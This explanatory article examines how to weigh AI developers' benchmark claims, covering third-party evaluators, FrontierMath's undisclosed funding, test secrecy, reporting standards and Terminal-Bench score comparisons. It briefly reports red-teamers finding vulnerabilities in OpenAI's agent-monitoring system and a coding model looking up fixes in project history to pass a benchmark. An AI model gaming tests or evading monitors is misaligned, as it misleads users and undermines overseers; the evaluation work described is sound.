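Depending on the assignment, the assessors may see unreleased versions of a model, source code, and training and evaluation data. Critics thought this access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of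 work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. That seems right, because evaluators who need permission to talk to most employees don't really have employee-like access.

Outsiders have still been able to publish criticism. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

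This work is about safety, and none of the four assignments at OpenAI includes checking the benchmark scores published with a new model. The planned work at Anthropic by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, comes closest, because it covers model evaluations as well as adversarial testing. A team that can see unreleased versions and evaluation data could probably confirm within a few days how a developer obtained a benchmark score, if asked.

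### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows why it matters who holds a benchmark's questions. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, and the first versions of its paper didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support in a revision on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's high score on the test.

In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

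He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI would use a held-out set to verify models' abilities independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would receive about 50 of them without solutions. A much higher score on the others than on these 50 would suggest that a model had learned from the solutions.

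This check can detect only a large effect. Suppose a model's true score is 25%, and the two groups of problems are equally hard. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of its score is 6.1 points on 50 problems and 2.8 points on the other 240 or so private problems. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.7 points. The difference would be statistically significant only if the model scored about 13 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

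As Besiroglu described it, the verbal agreement covered only training, so a developer could keep it and still use the problems to decide which version of a model to release.

There's no public evidence that OpenAI misused its access. If it had trained the released o3 on the solutions, the model should have done well when Epoch AI tested it on largely the same problems, but it scored only about 10%. That score isn't evidence either way about the December version. The main harm was that readers didn't know about the arrangement for the first six weeks, so they had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had misused its access.

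### Keeping questions secret from the developer

Even an evaluator that writes and owns all its questions has to send them to the developer or its cloud partner to test a closed model. An agentic test reveals more, because the requests also contain the task's files, the output of each tool and, if the model succeeds, a working solution.

The simplest protection is a contract that bars the developer from storing the requests or training on them. This costs little, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer has complied. Keeping the answers and the marking program on the evaluator's own machines also helps, although a developer that has the questions could still pay experts to answer them.

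ARC Prize reserves its fully private games for its competition, where entrants' programs run without internet access. This keeps developers from learning the games, but it also prevents ARC Prize from using them to score a model like Astra.

Another option is to keep writing new questions. Evaluators can then compare a model's results on the new questions with its results on equally difficult ones they have already sent to its developer. If the model does much better on the old questions, they have probably leaked. New questions are expensive when each requires a specialist, and the evaluator needs a lot of them, as calculated earlier.

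The developer could instead install the model on machines the evaluator controls. That would protect the questions completely, but it would expose the weights, which are far more valuable to the developer than the questions are to the evaluator. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which presumably protects OpenAI's secrets better than the assessors'. Open-weight models avoid this problem because their weights are already public.

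This secrecy makes the evaluator harder to check. Epoch AI publishes full records of its GPQA Diamond runs behind a check that blocks bots, which might otherwise copy the questions into training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes records for only ten public problems, so readers must trust it about the rest. According to a summary on the AISI website, Canada's AI safety institute has proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only details that could enable misuse or contaminate the test.

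Developers could help by disclosing how much their training data overlaps with the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none disclosed this adequately. Outsiders may therefore never find out that a secret test has leaked.

### Goodwill, haste and weak elicitation

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similarly close ties to a company would normally have to refuse to audit it.

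Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. As Gyges says, the comparison is weak because a bank can't send its supervisor away.

METR's record is its best reply to doubts about its independence. It has published security weaknesses at both companies, and it refused to treat any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as reliable. It also tries to mark the conclusions that rest on evidence readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used such evidence, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

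Marking these conclusions helps, but readers still can't check them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence itself should be public because the science of these risks is too young for anyone to rely on evaluators' private judgment. She adds that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Benchmark scores are easier to check because "88% on this test with these settings" is a specific claim that others can test. Social ties also matter less when a sceptic can repeat the measurement.

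Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers contribute to a common fund instead of each hiring its own evaluators. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing its fee. But the article would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. Because the Forum is an association of the developers themselves, the fund would need independent people to choose the evaluators.

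Time pressure is mainly a problem for evaluators with early access. If a developer provides a model a few days before launch, the evaluator can run only a few tests and has little time to investigate strange results. France's evaluation institute, whose advice also appears on the AISI site, recommends that evaluators with limited time and access start with the results that would affect a decision. METR has argued since at least January 2025 that testing before release isn't enough and that outsiders need to examine models during development. Evaluators that use the public interface rush partly by choice. They can take another month, though fewer people will be paying attention by then.

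Evaluators may also get worse performance from a model than its developer can. CAISI needed Z.ai's special prompt to get the best mathematics results from GLM-5.2, and ARC Prize's standard harness failed to measure much of what Sol could do. Epoch AI says its scores are accurate for its own settings but may not apply to others. That defence is fair for comparing models under the same conditions but weak for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

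Outside tests are sometimes more informative than a developer's own. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so the improvement didn't show. SecureBio's recommendation appeared only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

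### What the rules cover

Some of the existing standards and laws concern how to measure what a model can do, while others concern how a company manages risk.

| Rule | Binding? | Covers capability scores? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | No | Yes, for automated benchmarks of language models |
| STREAM | No | Only chemical and biological benchmarks |
| White House accord | No | Mainly safety practices |
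| EU AI Act | Yes | Only as evidence about serious risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers choose whether to sign | Only as evidence about serious risks |

NIST's draft AI 800-2, which CAISI released for comment in January 2026, is the closest thing to a general standard for launch-day scores. It gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Following it would make scores easier to interpret and repeat. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing, so a developer could follow it completely and still be the only one to have tested its model.

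STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include reporting the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and how well human experts do. Most of these criteria would suit a coding benchmark equally well.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Those seven included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers elicited the model's best performance, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

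Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figures suggest. One test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another met eight of 22. The best results were 11 of 23 in the Claude report and five of 19 in the Gemini report.

The omissions could affect how readers judge the models. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other studies, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

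Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They showed their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. The three reports also predate STREAM and were among the most detailed at the time, so they don't show whether developers would follow the checklist now, or how much is missing from less detailed reports.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers fix the elicitation problem by sharing sensitive details with an independent third party, which could then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. This could also work for agentic benchmarks, where developers may want to keep parts of their harness secret.

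The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes developers' own approach to third-party assessment. They see it as a way to confirm safety claims, provide a second method and add expertise they lack. The approach covers "critical safety capabilities and mitigations", and only where appropriate. A developer could follow it without letting any outsider check its scores for software repair.

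Governments are also trying to agree on good practice. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU.

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for cases such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. A high score in hacking could matter under these rules because it is evidence of danger, but a slightly inflated score for ordinary programming probably wouldn't.

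The code's early effect on openness seems small. Wan and colleagues found that only some of the 13 companies let outsiders test their models before release. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from changes in which companies and questions the index included. Companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

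## How should a reader weigh a developer's agentic result?

None of these rules requires an outsider to confirm a score for ordinary agentic work, so readers mostly have to judge such scores for themselves. Take a claim from 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Its launch table gave the new model 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. The benchmark has 66 hard tasks, in fields from software to science and security, that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Artificial Analysis had measured Astra at about 60%. To find out how much of Anthropic's lead is real, a reader can take six steps:

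1. Restate the claim exactly, because headlines often drop its conditions or change its meaning.
2. Identify the model, inference budget, harness, set of tasks and scoring rule, because a score applies only to that combination.
3. Find out who measured each rival's score, because a developer may not know how to get the best from a competitor's model.
4. Compare the lead with the differences that harnesses and chance can produce, because either could account for a small lead.
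5. Look for an outsider who tested both models in the same way, which removes most differences of method.
6. Ask whether the test resembles the intended use, because a real lead on the wrong tasks is worth little.

### What exactly did Anthropic claim?

Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* gives both scores and describes the gap as "8.5% higher efficiency". The gap is 8.5 percentage points, which makes Opus 5.5's score about 15% higher than Astra's. It also doesn't measure efficiency, because the score counts only completed tasks, not time or cost. On 66 tasks, 8.5 points is between five and six tasks.

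The benchmark version also matters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis measured the same model at 49.0% on version 4.0, which has harder tasks.

Most of the test conditions are in the notes to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort and used OpenAI's score for Astra at high effort, because those settings gave each model its highest score. Anthropic left its production safeguards on, and when they interrupted a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished it. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered Opus 5.5's score. It doesn't name the harness in the notes.

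A careful restatement of the headline would show that the two models were tested under different conditions: "In Anthropic's setup, at extra-high effort and with Opus 4.8 taking over some security tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. In OpenAI's setup, at high effort, Astra scored 57.9%."

Test conditions can also change between rows of the same table. For AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Anthropic used results from Zapier, the company behind the benchmark. Zapier ran Opus 5.5 without a substitute model and counted every safeguard intervention as a failure. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* lists 40% for Opus 5.5 on this test and 41.4% for Astra. Opus 5.5 might have scored higher than Astra if a substitute had finished the interrupted tasks, as one did on Terminal-Bench.

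### Who measured the rival?

Anthropic used OpenAI's own score for Astra, which avoided the risk of running a rival's model badly. But the two scores come from different setups, so the 8.5-point gap between them includes any effect of the difference in setup.

How large a lead looks can depend on who reported the scores. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for each Claude model, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 has 84.3 from OpenAI and 88.0 from Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 has 78.9 and 82.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8, so it leads Mythos 5 by 4.5 points if all the scores come from OpenAI, but by only 0.8 if each developer supplies its own.

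A developer can check its setup by running a model that already has a public score. Anthropic did this with Opus 5 and got 52.3%, close to the public leaderboard's 51.8%, which comes from five attempts per task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is good evidence that Anthropic's setup didn't inflate Opus 5's score, and it makes the 66.4% more credible. But it doesn't show how Astra would have done in the same setup.

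### Is 8.5 points more than noise?

Anthropic gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5's score. The formula from the GPQA comparison gives the same value for 330 independent attempts, so Anthropic probably ran each of the 66 tasks five times.

OpenAI doesn't publish a standard error for Astra's score. If it is also 2.6 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.7 points and the lead is about 2.3 times that, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

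The calculation slightly overstates the evidence for the lead. Both developers picked the effort setting with the highest score, and when two settings are equally good, picking the one that happened to score higher adds about 1.5 points on average. This raises both scores, so it partly cancels out in the difference between them. The standard error also treats five attempts at one task as five different tasks, so it understates how much the result could change with a new set of tasks.

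Differences in harness are harder to rule out. The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.7% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's team. Epoch AI saw differences of up to 15 points between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The lead is probably too large to be luck, but two different setups could easily produce it.

### Both models in one setup

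Artificial Analysis runs each model on all 66 tasks three times and averages the results. In a post reproduced in the newsletter The Code, the company describes mini-SWE-agent, its harness for version 4.0, as minimal and not specific to any model.

In this setup, Opus 5.5 and Astra tie at 59.6%, according to Artificial Analysis scores reported by Journal du Net. Artificial Analysis had earlier published 59.1% for Astra. Each model made 198 attempts, so the two Astra scores differ by one success.

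| Model | Developer's table | Artificial Analysis | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% (Anthropic) | 59.6% | −6.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% (OpenAI) | 52.0% | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% (Anthropic) | 49.0% | −3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% (OpenAI) | 59.6% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% (OpenAI) | 39.9% | +2.6 |

A comparison between two models is fair only when both use the same setup. All three Claude models score lower with Artificial Analysis than in the developers' tables, while both OpenAI models score higher. A reader who trusts outsiders more than developers might replace only Astra's score, which would put Opus 5.5 ahead by 6.8 points. But that would give Astra the benefit of the new setup while Opus 5.5 kept its higher score from the developers' tables. Replacing only Opus 5.5's score would be equally unfair and would leave a lead of 1.7 points.

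It isn't clear why the Claude models do worse there. Artificial Analysis ran most of these models at maximum effort, which may not be their best setting. The harness doesn't obviously explain the lower scores, because Anthropic's higher scores for Claude on version 2.1 also came from mini-SWE-agent. But two testers can use the same harness with different prompts and limits.

The tie is also imprecise. Each score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, which gives the difference a standard error of up to 4.9 points, so Opus 5.5 could be several points ahead or behind. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports another near-tie in a shared harness, with 87.64% for Opus 5.5 and 87.27% for Astra. But version 2.1 can't distinguish the models well, because it has only 89 tasks and both models solve most of them.

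The two models seem about equally good at terminal work, though Opus 5.5 may do better in a setup Anthropic has chosen. Someone who plans to use Claude Code should give the 66.4% some weight, since Anthropic's setup matched the Claude Code result for Opus 5. For someone building on a neutral harness, price may matter more than either score. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Astra costs $10 and $50. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so these prices alone don't show which model is cheaper to use.

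The same care applies to newer models. At the end of November, Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Anthropic's figure of 66.4% for Opus 5.5 would put it second, but Artificial Analysis's own figure of 59.6% puts it behind all three. The benchmark now also has a version 4.1, with the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the work.

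### A score for finishing and a score for getting partway

Two percentages can measure different things, even when they seem comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, but these figures don't necessarily show a 3.5-fold improvement.

Opus 4.8's 20.6% is the share of tasks it completed in full, while Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for tasks it only partly completed. Astra's score also covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Suppose every task has five requirements of equal value, and a model meets each with a probability of 72.6%, independently of the others. Its partial score will average 72.6%, but it will meet all five requirements only about 20% of the time (0.726⁵). Under these assumptions, two equally good models could have produced the two scores. Astra may well be much better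 than Opus 4.8, but these scores aren't enough to show it.

A fair comparison requires scores under the same rule. OpenAI's table gives partial scores on the offline tasks for Claude Opus 5 (70.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%). Under that rule, Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points.

Journal du Net's comparison has the opposite result, with Opus 5.5 at 81.8% on OSWorld 2.0 and Astra at 73.5%. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for Opus 5.5, as OpenAI says it did for Fable 5.1, the 8.3-point lead is between scores from different sets of tasks, graded in different ways.

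Artificial Analysis has measured how much the scoring method matters, using 657 of Zapier's office workflows. Its main score is the share of objectives the agent completes, and a workflow scores zero if the agent breaks a rule it was supposed to follow. Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows.

The scoring rule also affects which rivals look strong. Artificial Analysis compares Astra's partial score with those of Grok 4.6 (66.7%) and GLM-5.3 (62.2%). For complete workflows, it compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (28.3%). Grok apparently does well on parts of workflows but probably finishes fewer of them than Fable does. Partial credit is informative when a person will complete the work. If the agent sends invoices on its own, a reader should look at the score for complete workflows.

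### How often will it work every time?

An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time it gets the same job. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model has probability p of completing a particular task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = p^k

At 80% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

It would be a mistake to apply this formula to a benchmark average. A benchmark contains easy and hard tasks, and its pass^k is the average of p^k over all of them. Here are three benchmarks on which a model averages 80%:

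| Chance of success on each task | Average score | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 17% |
| 100% on half, 60% on the other half | 80% | 51% |
| 100% on four-fifths, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, the easy half contributes 50 points and the hard half less than one. The average can't fall below 17%, because raising a probability to the eighth power shrinks low probabilities by a much larger proportion than high ones. In the third row, the model is perfectly consistent, so extra attempts at a task it fails would never help.

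The 17% does apply to a user who gives the agent eight different jobs, each drawn at random from the same mix. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.8⁸ on any of the three benchmarks. A company that runs the same job every day instead needs to know the success rate for that job, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Most published averages show very little about how consistently an agent solves the same task. Opus 5.5's 59.6% on Terminal-Bench corresponds to 118 successes in 198 attempts. If it solved 39 tasks all three times and one other task once, its pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three attempts) is about 59%. But pass^3 would be zero if it never solved any task more than twice. The actual figure must lie somewhere in that range, and Astra could have the same average with quite different reliability.

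An evaluator with several attempts per task can estimate pass^k directly. For each task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, which is too high on average because the observed rate is uncertain. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

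### From passing tests to useful work

A fair and reliable score may still not predict how useful the model will be. OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes three coding benchmarks that rank the models quite differently:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE | FrontierCode Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% |
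| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost level with Astra on DeepSWE but scores only a third as high on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 gained 11 points over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench and lost two or three points on each of the other tests. Some of these differences come from settings, and the small ones may be due to chance. Still, a customer who upgraded to Fable 5.1 because of its Terminal-Bench result might have seen no benefit on the kind of work in FrontierCode.

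FrontierCode is the closest of the three to ordinary software work, because it measures whether a project's maintainers would merge the agent's change, not only whether the change passes tests. This matters because the maintainers in METR's review would have rejected many fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept two-thirds of those fixes, only 40% of the tasks end in a usable change. An agent that passes on only 50%, but has 90% of those fixes accepted, would do better, with 45%.

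Maintainers' verdicts aren't a perfect measure of usefulness either. In real use, an agent can respond to a reviewer's comments, so a rejected first version may need only a small correction. But someone has to read the code, and benchmark scores don't include the time this takes.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) made a newer version of FrontierCode 15% of its Intelligence Index. The tasks are private, which helps against contamination, but they come from Cognition, which makes its own coding agent. The index has also moved towards private tests, and those with private tasks or answers now make up 60% of its weight.

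Readers can compare a benchmark with their own work fairly quickly. Terminal-Bench tasks come with instructions and an automatic check, and the agent works alone. If a company has vague requests, old code and staff who answer the agent's questions, it would be using the agent differently from how the benchmark tests it. A general ranking can help the company choose two or three candidates, but it will then learn more by testing them on its own tasks.

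### Trying twenty tasks of one's own

A team that wants to test an agent should start with real jobs it has recently finished, since it knows what a good result looks like. It should choose the jobs before any model attempts them, ideally by taking every job from a given week, because people who pick jobs by hand tend to choose unusually interesting ones or ones that are easy to describe.

For each job, the team writes down what counts as success. It then gives every model the same instructions, tools, time and budget, in the harness it intends to use at work. Each attempt should start from a fresh copy of the files with the finished solution removed. Whoever marks the results shouldn't know which model produced them. The team also records the cost of each attempt and the minutes a person spent checking and repairing the work, and reads some of the transcripts to look for shortcuts.

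Twenty tasks is a small sample, however. If an agent completes 14 of them, its observed success rate is 70%, but the 95% interval is about 48% to 85%. Even a perfect result is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing all 20.

Comparing two models is harder still, because only the tasks that one completes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose model A completes 15 of 20 tasks and model B completes 11, with five that only A completed and one that only B completed. If the models were equally good, each of those six tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. So even a lead of 20 percentage points may be luck. With 20 tasks, the smallest lead that could reach the conventional 5% threshold is 30 points, when the tasks that only one model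 completed split six to none.

Detecting a lead as small as Anthropic's takes far more work. If two models differ on 30% of tasks and one is truly 8.5 points better, a team needs about 320 tasks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Running the same 20 tasks repeatedly measures how consistent the models are on those tasks, but not how they would do on others. So a team that can run 60 attempts and mainly wants a better estimate of the average should run 60 tasks once each instead of 20 tasks three times. Repeats make sense when the team wants to know pass^k for a job it will run often.

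A small trial is much better at uncovering problems. A fault that occurs in one job in ten has an 88% chance of showing up at least once in 20 jobs. The team may discover that the agent can't open the team's files, that it makes changes nobody asked for, or that checking its work takes longer than doing the job. The team will also notice if one model is far better than the other. If the trial ends in a near-tie, the team can choose on price, speed or convenience without losing much.

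### When the developer's figure deserves weight

A developer's score deserves the most weight when outsiders have everything they need to repeat the test: the exact model, the effort setting, the harness and prompts, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring program. Even before anyone repeats the test, disclosing these details makes it riskier for the developer to publish a number that others can't reproduce. Anthropic's notes on Terminal-Bench are good but incomplete. They give the effort settings, the standard error and the treatment of safeguards, but they don't identify the harness.

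Transcripts let outsiders check how a model got its score, which a list of settings can't do. Without the transcripts its developer released, outsiders would not have discovered that IQuest-Coder had looked up fixes in the project history. A score is therefore more credible when many people have searched its transcripts and found nothing wrong.

Agreement with outside runs is also strong evidence, especially when the outsider used its own setup. Anthropic reports two such checks for Opus 5. One is the Terminal-Bench result. The other is on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where Anthropic got 29.0% and the public leaderboard lists 30.0%. These checks support Anthropic's way of running the tests, but they can't rule out a fault in the tests themselves.

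Often, though, the developer's figure is the only evidence because no outsider has run the test yet. A reader can then adjust the figure by the gap between the developer's previous scores and outsiders' scores, rather than ignore it. Before Opus 5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis had measured Opus 5 at 3.3 points below Anthropic's score. Subtracting the same amount from Opus 5.5's 66.4% gives 63.1%, four points above the 59.1% that Artificial Analysis had published for Astra. The lead later turned out to be zero in that setup, so the four-point forecast was too high, but it was much closer than 8.5 points.

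Outside evaluators will never test some figures. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.9% on its internal database migration tasks, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, and 57.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison with Sol is useful because OpenAI built both models, knows how to run them, and has little reason to understate Sol's score except to make Astra look better. The comparison with Fable deserves less weight because OpenAI chose the tasks, could have used them to guide Astra's development, and may not have found the settings in which Fable works best.
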